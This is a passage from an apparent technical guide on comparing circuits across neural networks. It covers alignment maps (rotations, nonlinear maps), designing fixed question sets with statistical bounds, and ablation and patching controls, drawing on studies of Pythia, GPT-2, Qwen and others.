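DFA has two further weaknesses as an alignment map for a transfer probe. W doesn't match components one to one, because it can relate each component of the larger model to every component of the smaller one. It also predicts only how important a component is, and two equally important components can perform different functions.

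A more flexible map fit the tasks it was trained on better but generalized less well to new ones. Replacing W with a small neural network raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when training and test used the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on tasks left out of training.

### A rotation of the activation space

The maps so far pair whole components. Networks may also store information along directions in the residual stream, where a direction is a particular combination of the stream's numbers. Two networks could store the same information along different directions. Rotating one network's residual stream space can line up these directions while preserving lengths and angles, but this assumes that the two streams have the same number of dimensions and nearly the same geometry. Networks of different widths need a more general linear map, like those used in stitching.

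McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this idea on nine copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different seeds, and on much smaller transformers trained to check brackets. The test used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks in which an encoder converts an activation into a list of learned features, most of them inactive, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Explained variance measures the quality of the rebuilt activation. It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

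An autoencoder trained on one Pythia copy failed on the others. Average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and it was negative in most of them. McCann then ran the same text through both networks and calculated the rotation R that brings their activations closest together:

R = the rotation that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖

Here A₁ and A₂ are tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per token. The double bars denote the total size of the difference. This standard calculation is called orthogonal Procrustes. After the rotation, the same autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.85–0.99.

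The rotations' average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and uniformly random rotations in the model's 512 dimensions would average about 32. An entry in one network's residual stream therefore gives almost no information about the same entry in another's. McCann found a smaller shift between an early and a final snapshot of one Pythia copy, where a rotation raised explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73. That result comes from one layer and one pair of snapshots, but it is another reason not to match entries by position across a long stretch of training.

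The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the bracket models, the rotated activations scored 0.976–0.990, but random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations scored 0.94–0.98, so most of the score can come from matching those statistics. McCann also checked whether individual features were active on the same tokens in different Pythia copies. The rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, a clear improvement but far from a full match.

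Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia copy, the decoders' feature directions matched closely before any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93 in the middle layers. If a random rotation separates the two networks, those directions should not match, because directions in 512 dimensions rarely lie close together by chance. McCann proposes that the decoders match and only the encoders read from a rotated space, but both halves of an autoencoder work on the same activations. A trivial cause, such as starting both autoencoders from the same random weights, needs to be ruled out.

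McCann's ablation results are the most relevant to a transfer probe. McCann aligned the weights of pairs of bracket models by reordering heads and neurons, rescaling neurons and rotating the residual stream. The effects of ablating ten components in one network then correlated with the effects in the other at only 0.52–0.69, below the 0.99 that McCann had set in advance as the threshold for success. The networks gave nearly identical answers, so similar behaviour and a careful alignment did not guarantee similar responses to ablation.

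McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors (directions added to a network's activations to change its behaviour) before moving them to another network. However, McCann's post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), lists it as an untested prediction that rotation helps interventions carry over. The paper is a preprint by one author, and nobody has yet reported an independent replication or a test on a large model.

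### An arbitrary nonlinear map

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfect match is meaningless if there is no limit on the map. Allowing only rotations may still be too strict, because networks perform nonlinear computations and may store some of their information nonlinearly.

Their work matches a network to an algorithm instead of to another network. A researcher can build a transfer probe the same way, by describing the first network's circuit as an algorithm and then looking for that algorithm in the second network.

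In one example sentence, John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. A simple algorithm for identifying the recipient stores one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and answers with the other name. To look for this variable in a layer of the network, the researcher trains a map φ that converts the layer's activations into a new list of numbers. The map must be reversible so that its inverse, φ⁻¹, can turn any such list back into activations. The researcher reserves some entries of the list for the variable and then tests the map.

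1. Run the sentence in which John gives the drink, and apply φ to the activations.
2. Do the same for the sentence in which Mary gives it.
3. Copy the reserved entries from Mary's list into John's.
4. Apply φ⁻¹, put the result back into the network, and let the run continue.

The variable now records that the second person is the giver, so the algorithm predicts "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. The researcher trains φ to maximize this share.

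Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any network, some φ gives a perfect match, provided that five assumptions hold:

- **Countable inputs:** one can list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of all finite texts.
- **Distinct activations:** two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
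- **Enough room:** the network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- **Correct answers:** the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, though not guaranteed. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps its inputs distinct if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to produce every possible answer.

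The swap shows why the theorem holds. Every input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input sentence, compute who the giver is, and write the answer into the reserved entries, even if the network never represents the giver. After the swap, the list is usually a combination that no real sentence produces, so nothing constrains which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. The assumption about outputs guarantees that some activations lead to the algorithm's answer, and φ⁻¹ can return those. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that φ performed.

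The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried maps of increasing complexity: no transformation, a linear map restricted to rotations and reflections, and reversible neural networks of various sizes.

The first task was to say whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. In a small trained network, the linear map found the two equality checks less reliably in the third layer than in earlier ones, but a nonlinear map found them with nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The linear result therefore does not establish that the network handles the checks only in its early layers. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

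Sutter and colleagues also tested indirect object identification, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. With a nonlinear map, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The proof does not cover this result, because untrained models do not solve the task and so violate the theorem's last assumption. In the largest model, which begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, while the linear map did so only once the model was fully trained.

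Some matches failed. For an algorithm that copies the first input, accuracy stayed around 50% with all the maps, apparently because even the nonlinear ones were too small. More importantly, the nonlinear map for indirect object identification failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. It had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split between training and test sentences would not have revealed the problem.

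### What justifies a restricted map

The natural reply is to restrict the map. Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that, under early theories, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, and many philosophers concluded that the criteria had to be stricter. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax mappings can also support too many claims about what a system represents. They think these questions are most usefully approached through generalisation and prediction.

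A restriction on the map needs a reason that does not depend on the result the researcher wants, and the best reason comes from the architecture. A map that only undoes a reordering of heads or neurons adds no computation, because their order does not affect the network's function. The same is true of a map that only undoes a rotation of the residual stream in some architectures, once the scaling factors of the normalisation steps are absorbed into the neighbouring weights.

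Linear maps in general have a weaker justification. They rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information along directions in their activation space. Many interpretability methods rely on it successfully, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information stored nonlinearly. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the hypothesis holds for the features in question. Otherwise the researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted rule for doing so. Researchers who train linear probes argued over the same trade-off and never settled how complex a probe should be.

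In some of the experiments, interchange intervention accuracy with a linear map was higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that even a linear map may partly learn the task.

A practical way to test any kind of map is to check whether it generalises. A map that has captured something real about the network should work on new names, new templates and perhaps new tasks. Both the failure on unfamiliar names and DFA's results with a more flexible map suggest that this test can expose overfitting. Passing the test is not proof, because a map could learn a rule that generalises but the network does not use.

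A map restricted to linear functions may miss the giver's position if the second network stores it nonlinearly, even if both networks use the same algorithm. A failed match under a restricted map is therefore weak evidence that the two networks compute differently. Reports should always state which kind of map was used to get a probe's result.

### Fixing the map and testing it on an untrained network

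The researcher should choose the strictest map that suits the pair of networks and fit it on data that the probe does not use. The fitting data and the probe should have different names or numbers, and preferably different templates, not just different sentences. The researcher then freezes the map before running any of the probe's questions. Any later change to the map requires a new set of questions.

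The fitting objective also matters. Orthogonal Procrustes only makes two sets of activations similar and doesn't directly optimize for successful interventions. A map trained on successful interventions does, so a high score from it needs stronger controls.

The most important control is to repeat the whole fit on an untrained network with the second network's architecture but random weights, giving the map the same data, amount of training and number of attempts. If swaps between John and Mary sentences succeed 95% of the time in the trained network and 93% of the time in the untrained one, the map itself is almost certainly producing the successes. If the untrained network stays near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two names, this explanation becomes much less likely. Several random seeds are better than one, since a single untrained network may be unusual.

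The control works differently for other maps. For a map that matches heads by their attention patterns, the untrained network shows how high the best match can be by chance. This baseline may be high, because untrained heads often spread their attention almost evenly and so look alike. For a learned assignment like DFA, scrambling the first network's scores is more informative, because it tests whether the map depends on the first network's circuit.

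A map that scores low on an untrained network may still compute part of the task itself when fitted to a trained one. Training on ordinary text makes information about names and word order easier to extract, even in a network that never learns the task, and a simple map could use that information to compute the missing steps. The researcher can check for this by repeating the fit on a trained network that fails the task, such as an early snapshot of the second network.

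## Choosing the fixed set of questions

After freezing the alignment map, the researcher chooses the questions both networks will answer. This choice limits which differences the probe can find. If two networks differ only in how they carry digits when adding, sums without a carry will never reveal the difference, no matter how many the probe contains.

### Templates and pairs

A question family begins with a few templates, such as "When A and B went to the store, B gave a drink to". Filling in different names, places and objects turns each template into many questions. Every question also needs a partner for patching, which should differ from it in one relevant fact. In name completion, the partner can change only who gives the drink.

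The altered prompt paired with each question matters as much as the question itself. In *MIB*, which introduced the benchmark of that name, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that the altered prompt largely defines the task. If it contains a randomly chosen name instead of a different giver, the experiment tests whether a network prefers the right name to a random one. A component that only tracks which names appear in the sentence could then look important, even if it doesn't help work out who receives the drink.

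Sometimes the relevant fact cannot change alone. For example, changing whether a sum has a carry requires changing its units digits. The pair 23 + 14 = 37 and 28 + 19 = 47 comes close to isolating the carry, because the tens digits in the question and the units digit of the answer stay the same. The pair 23 + 14 and 21 + 16 changes the units digits but neither the carry nor the answer. Using both pairs helps a researcher tell whether a component responds to the carry or just to a change in the digits.

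Both networks must also be able to answer the questions and their partners, or the probe will compare a network that can do the task with one that can't. Mueller and colleagues focus on combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Of their four models, only Llama-3.1 8B reaches that level on addition, and GPT-2 Small gets no sums right. They also use only names that form a single token in every model. Otherwise, the same sentence could have different numbers of tokens in two networks, and a patch at the fifth position would affect different words.

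The researcher should keep some templates out of the earlier steps, because putting new names in an old template does not test whether the match survives a change of wording. Before using them, the researcher should check that the circuit still works on these templates in the first network, since a different template can activate a different circuit. Results on familiar and unfamiliar material should also go in separate columns. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* similarly separates its transfer results into tasks seen in training, similar tasks and new tasks.

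### An illustration with two adders

One network might add two-digit numbers correctly, while another drops the carry from the units. The second network would answer 27 + 15 with 32 instead of 42. It would still write a hundreds digit when the tens digits sum to 10 or more, so both networks would answer 64 + 52 with 116.

The two networks agree on every question whose units digits sum to 9 or less, and otherwise their answers differ by exactly 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 55 cause no carry, because a 0 can go with any of ten digits, a 1 with nine, and so on down to a 9 with one. Questions with any of the other 45 pairs distinguish the networks.

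If the researcher draws the units digits at random, a few questions are usually enough to reveal the difference. The chance that five questions all avoid a carry is 0.55⁵, or about 5%, and for ten questions it is about 0.3%. Questions that someone has written by hand or filtered can miss the difference. For instance, if every number uses only the digits 0 to 4, no sum has a carry. Both networks then score 100%, even though the no-carry network would fail the same accuracy check on ordinary sums.

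Other differences affect so few questions that a random set can miss them. Suppose another network carries from the units to the tens but uses only the original tens digits to determine whether the answer needs a hundreds digit. It gets sums like 57 + 48 wrong, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the carry raises the total to 10. Only about 4.4% of two-digit sums are of this kind, so a set of 20 random questions would include none about 40% of the time.

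It helps to write down at least two procedures that could solve the task, work out how each would answer, and reserve part of the set for questions they would answer differently. Some procedures, such as two ways of computing XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), give the same answer to every question, so only interventions can distinguish them. In those cases, the researcher writes down the answer to expect from each procedure after a patch. For example, if a network represents the carry, patching that carry from 28 + 19 into 23 + 14 should change its answer from 37 to 47.

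### The name-completion circuit on altered prompts

Small changes in wording can reveal a lot about a circuit, as the best-known one in GPT-2 Small shows. Researchers described this circuit, which performs indirect object identification, as a simple procedure that finds the names in a sentence, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this procedure should fail. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves none. A longer variant adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary is mentioned three times.

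Several simple rules give the right answer to the ordinary prompt, and the variants distinguish between some of them. The table shows what each rule would output for prompts that begin with "When John and Mary".

| Rule | Ordinary prompt | Mary named twice | Mary named three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the name that occurs once | Mary | no answer | no answer |
| Discard the most repeated name | Mary | tie | John |
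| Output the name that comes first | John | John | John |
| Output the name that is not the giver's | Mary | Mary | Mary |

If every prompt began with "When Mary and John", a network could also be right every time by outputting whichever name came first. A set with only one name order could not rule out that the network was doing this.

Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured how strongly the network preferred the right name using the logit difference, here the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. They took the same measurement for the original circuit on its own and for new circuits that they recovered on the altered prompts.

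| Prompts | Whole network | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The network still prefers "Mary" on the altered prompts, with about 89% confidence on the shorter variant. So the three-step procedure is at best an incomplete description of what GPT-2 Small does. More surprisingly, the original circuit does better than the full network, with a preference about 2.6 times as strong on the longer variant.

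This success comes from the way researchers test circuits. To run the circuit on its own, they replace every path outside it with averages. In the original circuit, only the second mention of the giver has a path into the duplicate-detecting heads, because no other name repeats in ordinary prompts. On the altered prompts, the averaging removes the repeated "Mary" from those heads' input. They detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit suppresses it and predicts "Mary". In the full network, the heads receive both repeated names.

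If we run only the isolated circuits from two networks on these prompts, they could show excellent agreement because of the test procedure itself. The probe should therefore also record the whole networks' answers.

The new circuits reuse all 26 components and 110 edges of the original. They add 10 edges for the shorter variant and 20 for the longer one, mostly to take in the extra mentions of Mary. This is some evidence that a circuit found on one template will matter on another. However, the search started from the original circuit, which favours reuse, and the new circuits account for only 77–78% of the network's preference. The study also covers only one model and one task. Wu and colleagues found much less sharing between templates in the same model, although they studied subject-verb agreement and used a different search method.

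The order of the names also mattered. On the shorter variant, the network's logit difference was about 2.8 when the recipient came first and 1.2 when the giver did. Nainani and colleagues traced this partly to a head in layer 2 that attends mostly to whichever name appears first. None of the rules in the table predicts this pattern, so a probe for this task should contain both orders in equal numbers, scored separately.

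### Splitting a task into subtasks

Even a task as uniform as addition may not have a single circuit. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by how many digits each of the two numbers has, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun estimated how much ablating each of the more than 79,000 edges in Google's Gemma-2-2B would change the model's performance. Sun then ranked the edges by importance and compared the subtasks' rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

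With a threshold of 0.6 for calling two circuits equivalent, the subtasks fell into roughly five groups. For example, sums of equally long numbers were in one group, and sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number. The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one group, and most groups appear as the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.79.

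Gemma was much less accurate at adding a two-digit and a six-digit number when the two-digit number came first. On 1,000 problems per subtask, it got 47% right in that order and 70% right in the other. Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition. The accuracy gap is better evidence for this than the rankings are, because different edges can carry out the same procedure, as Sun acknowledges and the copying study showed.

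A probe containing only sums of equally long numbers would miss all this. Averaging over every length could also hide that two networks match closely on half the subtasks and hardly at all on the rest. The researcher should therefore choose the subtasks beforehand and report a score for each. Sun names another natural division of addition, between sums with a carry and sums without one, and this is the division that separates the two adders.

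It is also useful to include pairs of questions that differ only in ways that should not affect the answer. Sun gave Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, logical expressions containing only "not", "True" and "False". Parentheses cannot change the value of such an expression, but adding them reduced the model's performance by 40%, and the model used significantly different circuits with and without them. Expressions without parentheses could not reveal this difference between Phi-1.5 and a network that gave the same answers with and without them.

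### Networks that agree on ordinary questions

Ordinary test questions can conceal large differences between networks. The classic demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

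On new examples of the kind used in training, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. This rule fails on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", and the networks' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

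HANS also contains examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", and each of the 100 networks scored at least 99% on passive sentences like this. Like the sums without a carry, these examples confirm that a network can do the task, but they cannot separate networks that use the shortcut from networks that don't.

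*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the networks that relied on the shortcut and those that didn't also lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that any gradual change from the weights of a network in one group to those of a network in the other passes through weights that perform much worse.

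It is less clear how far the result applies to today's models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites two more recent studies in which fine-tuned models did well on unfamiliar data. Both phrased the task as text for the model to complete, whereas McCoy and colleagues had added a classifier with random starting weights. Pretraining also seems fairly consistent on average. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, nine random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and training mostly followed the same course apart from a few outlier runs. Fine-tuning can still be erratic. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy of 18.22 across five seeds on one language task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points.

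None of these later results shows that networks with similar average scores will agree on questions designed to tell them apart. A researcher still has to include such questions and look at the answers.

### Fixing the set in advance

Once the set is complete, the researcher freezes the questions and the partner assigned to each. Both networks are then tested on the same questions with the same interventions, and later networks can be too. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, supplies a fixed altered prompt for every question. It compares interpretability methods rather than pairs of networks, but in either case the scores would be hard to interpret if each team chose its own partners.

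Freezing the set also prevents researchers from selecting questions after seeing the results. Suppose two networks disagree on 10% of questions. A set of 20 independent questions will show no disagreement about 12% of the time. A researcher who tries ten such sets and reports the best one has a 73% chance of reporting perfect agreement.

MIB protects against a subtler form of selection by dividing its questions into four parts. Researchers find their circuits on the training questions, adjust their methods on the validation questions, and check their progress on a public test set. The fourth part is a private test set that nobody outside the project sees. Researchers upload their circuits, and the organisers run them on it. For indirect object identification, the private questions use names and objects absent from the public training and test sets, so a circuit or map that works only for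 familiar names should score badly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used this arrangement, and reports circuit scores only from the private questions.

A transfer probe could work the same way. Someone who has not worked on the alignment map would hold the final questions, and the researcher would hand over the circuit, the map and a written prediction for each intervention.

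A fixed set also has drawbacks, most obviously that it preserves its author's blind spots. If nobody thought of the carry when writing the questions, running them on more networks will not test it. A researcher who thinks of a new kind of question halfway through should still ask it, but report it separately as exploratory and include it in the next version of the set.

People also gradually adapt their methods to a test they use often. Mueller and colleagues warn that repeatedly studying the same tasks can encourage such narrow improvement, and they chose two of MIB's four tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them. Keeping the questions private slows this adaptation but doesn't stop it, because every reported score reveals a little about them. Periodically generating new questions with the same procedure helps.

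A fixed set can also exaggerate small differences between networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning the smaller of two BERT models to recognise paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80% between runs on the test set, but an estimated 0.21% on the whole population of such questions. Most of the apparent variation therefore came from the particular questions in the test set. The best 15% of runs on one set of questions were only 0.09% better than average on another. For the larger BERT model, the standard deviation was 2.24% on the test set and an estimated 2.08% on the population, so most of the variation was real. A second set of questions drawn in the same way can help distinguish real differences from those caused by the choice of questions.

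### How many questions are enough

Suppose the two networks agree on every question. How often might they still disagree on others? If they disagree on a share *p* of all the questions the researcher could have drawn, the chance that *n* independent questions reveal no disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no disagreements, the bound is 13.9% for 20 questions and 1.5% for 200. For larger sets, it is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. A single disagreement among 200 questions raises the bound to about 2.35%. Some of MIB's sets are small by this standard. Its private multiple-choice set about object colours has only 50 questions, which would give a bound of 5.8% if they were independent.

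The bound applies only to questions drawn the same way as those tested. If the two adders agree on 200 sums without a carry, the researcher may conclude that they disagree on at most 1.5% of such sums. They disagree, however, on 45% of sums with random units digits. Testing more sums without a carry would lower the 1.5% bound but not the 45% disagreement rate.

Questions built from one template are also not independent. If two networks treat a template alike for one pair of names, they will probably do so for the next pair, so the second question adds less information than the first. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent questions the set is worth:

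effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of questions per template, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on questions from the same template. *ρ* is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if every question from a template gives the same result. For 200 questions, 50 per template, with *ρ* = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 200 questions count as about 13 independent ones. The table uses this figure in the formula for the upper bound. The result is approximate but shows the size of the effect.

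| Question set (*ρ* = 0.3 within templates) | Effective *n* | Upper bound on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent questions | 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 independent questions | 200 | 1.5% |
| 200 questions, 40 templates of 5 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 200 questions, 4 templates of 50 | 13 | 21% |
| 2,000 questions, 4 templates of 500 | 13 | 20% |

Using ten times as many questions from the same four templates barely changes the result. The effective number of questions cannot exceed the number of templates divided by *ρ*, however many names the researcher fills in. This limit is about 13 for four templates. MIB's arithmetic questions use six templates, so their limit would be 20 if *ρ* were also 0.3 there. Adding templates therefore helps much more than adding names, although templates take longer to write.

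The value of 0.3 is only an example, and the researcher has to estimate *ρ* for the task at hand. A set without any disagreements can't provide an estimate, because its results don't vary. It is better to use a graded measurement, such as how far each patch shifts the logit difference, on a pilot set with other networks. If no estimate is available, the cautious choice is to count each template as one question.

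Probes that compare average scores instead of counting disagreements require calculating the smallest difference they could reliably detect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this difference for its test of whether circuits work better on their own word band than on others. With 15 comparisons per model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but the same circuits appear in several of them, so the smallest detectable advantage may be larger.

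## Removing and patching the matched parts in each network

After fixing the map and the questions, the researcher intervenes on the matched parts in each network. Any activations inserted into a network come from another run of that same network. Passing activations from one network into the other is a separate experiment. For each network, the researcher records how much each intervention on each part changed the answers. This record is the network's profile, and the researcher then compares the two profiles.

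A profile can mix several kinds of intervention, which support different claims and need different controls.

| Operation | What an effect shows | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the part | the network needs it for these answers | removing random parts of the same number and type from the same layers |
| Remove the part, then restore its own activation at some positions | where in the text the network needs it | restoring it at the other positions |
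| Insert the part's clean activation into a run on the altered prompt | the activation is enough to bring the answer back | doing the same with random parts |
| Patch in its activation from a question that asks for a different operation | the part carries the operation | patches that keep the operation or the answer the same, and random patches of the same size |

### Removing parts

Removing a large enough set of parts from a network usually lowers its accuracy, whatever the parts do. Li and Subramani therefore measure a circuit's necessity against a random set of the same size and type from outside it:

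necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact network

Suppose a network scores 90% intact, 80% with the random set removed and 35% with the circuit removed. Its necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. Dividing by the intact accuracy makes it easier to compare networks whose intact accuracies differ. For circuits made of whole components, necessity was clearly positive on five of the six tasks. It was low for evaluating logical expressions, even though mostly the same parts recurred from one expression to the next.

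The random parts should also come from the same layers as the circuit. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared ablation effects in three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by what they attend to and replaced their outputs with averages, then did the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers. When the task was to continue a sequence such as the days of the week, all five heads selected in OLMo 1B were in the first layer, and removing them reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But removing five random heads from that layer reduced accuracy by 57.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Most of the damage therefore came from disrupting the first layer, which processes the input for every later part.

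Xu often expresses such comparisons as ratios, which are misleading when the random sets do almost no damage. On name completion, one group of heads did 34 times as much damage as random heads in one model, and another group did 7.4 times as much in a second model. But the two results are about equally strong relative to the spread among the random sets, at 3.4 and 3.9 standard deviations.

Removing parts together can also give a different result from removing them separately. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy on name completion by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the giver lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and reversed the model's preference, with the logit difference falling from +4.00 to −0.47. A profile built only from separate removals would underestimate how much the network relies on the two groups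 together.

Conversely, removing heads as a group can obscure what each one does. In another task, the prompt says where two people live and the model has to recall one of the cities. Removing five of OLMo's heads together lowered accuracy by about 27 points. When Xu removed them one at a time, accuracy fell for three of the removals, rose by 13 points for the fourth and barely changed for the fifth. A second network could show the same 27-point drop even if its heads had quite different individual effects.

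Accuracy alone can miss an effect, so a probe should also record the logit difference. In the third model, OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the giver left accuracy on name completion almost unchanged, but the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still chose the right name, by a much smaller margin.

### Restoring parts

After a researcher zeroes a head at every position, restoring its activation at only some positions is more informative than restoring it everywhere, which predictably removes the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) measures the share of the damage that each partial restoration repairs.

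Restoring the activations of two ablated heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave opposite results. For a head in layer 23 that matters for arithmetic, restoring the activation over the answer repaired all the damage, but restoring it over the question repaired only 2%. For a head in layer 0 that matters for questions about clock times, restoring it over the question repaired 82%, and over the answer 6%. Ablation alone would show only that the model needs both heads. If matched heads in two networks differ in this way, the map may have paired heads with different functions.

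This kind of repair does not show that a head is sufficient for the task, because the rest of the network still processes the same question normally. To test sufficiency, the researcher inserts the clean activation into a run on the altered prompt, or runs the whole circuit on its own.

### Patching between paired questions

To find out what a part carries, the researcher patches it between questions that ask for different things. For example, the target could be "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" and the source could be "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation from the source to the target should push the answer from 3:00 towards 7:00.

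However, the same activation might carry the times in the question, the format of the answer or the answer itself. Quirke uses four controls to separate these possibilities:

- **Same computation:** the source also asks for subtraction, but with different wording or numbers. An activation that carries only the operation should change nothing, because the target already asks for subtraction.
- **Same answer:** the source asks for a different operation but has the same answer as the target, such as "What time is it 1 hour after 2:00?" If this patch moves the scores as much as the main one, the effect probably comes from the answer or from general context.
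- **Random:** the patch is a random change of the same size, which shows how far any disturbance that large would move the answer.
- **Same prompt:** the target receives its own activation back. Any effect indicates a fault in the procedure.

Quirke also requires the patch to change which answer the model ranks first. A small shift in probability shows that the part influences the answer, but not that the patch transferred an operation.

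### Quirke's stress test

Researchers often assign a head a role after finding that removing it hurts performance, that its activation contains the relevant information, and that restoring the activation recovers performance. Quirke tested whether heads that pass these checks also carry an operation that works in another prompt.

The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on five families of computation questions: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as being odd or prime), dates, and clock times. A sixth family, of factual questions such as naming a capital, served as a control. Each family had 25 questions built from fixed templates. Quirke then collected four kinds of evidence.

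1. **Necessity.** For each model and family, the study selected the five heads whose removal damaged that family most, relative to the worst-hit other family. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the five heads were cleanly selective. In two they also did wider damage, and in three they failed the test.
2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier identified the question family from the five heads' outputs with 76–93% accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so this evidence does little to single out the selected heads.
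3. **Repair within the same prompt.** This is the partial restoration described above.
4. **Transfer to another prompt.** The study patched heads between questions that ask for different operations and compared the results with the controls.

The clock-time questions in Qwen show how the first three can succeed while the fourth fails. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other family of questions. (A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.) The leading head was in layer 0. Restoring its activation over the question repaired 82% of the damage, so it looked like a good candidate for carrying the choice between adding and subtracting.

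When Quirke patched that head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, the log probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which made the answer about 3.4 times as likely. In the same-computation control, where there was no new operation to transfer, the rise was 1.338 nats, or a factor of about 3.8. The first rise is therefore not evidence that the patch transferred addition. Unrelated answers in the right format also became more likely, so Quirke concludes that the patch moved the general context of the source question. Patching all five heads gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 nats against 1.600 for the control.

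The head might still carry the operation along with that context, but the experiment gives no evidence of it. The questions were also hard for Qwen. Before the control patch, Qwen ranked the right answer first on only 62.5% of them, below the 75% accuracy that Mueller and colleagues look for in their benchmark.

The important quantity in a transfer probe is the difference between the patch's effect and the control's effect. Suppose that in a second network, patching the matched head raises the source's answer by 1.2 nats and the control raises it by 0.1. The matched head's raw effect would be almost the same in both networks, but only the second network would show evidence that the head carries the operation.

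The other heads that Quirke tested this way also failed. The table includes only the individual heads and sets of five heads for which restoring the activation over the question repaired most of the damage.

| Model and questions | Heads | Damage repaired | Change in source's answer (nats) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | control rose more |
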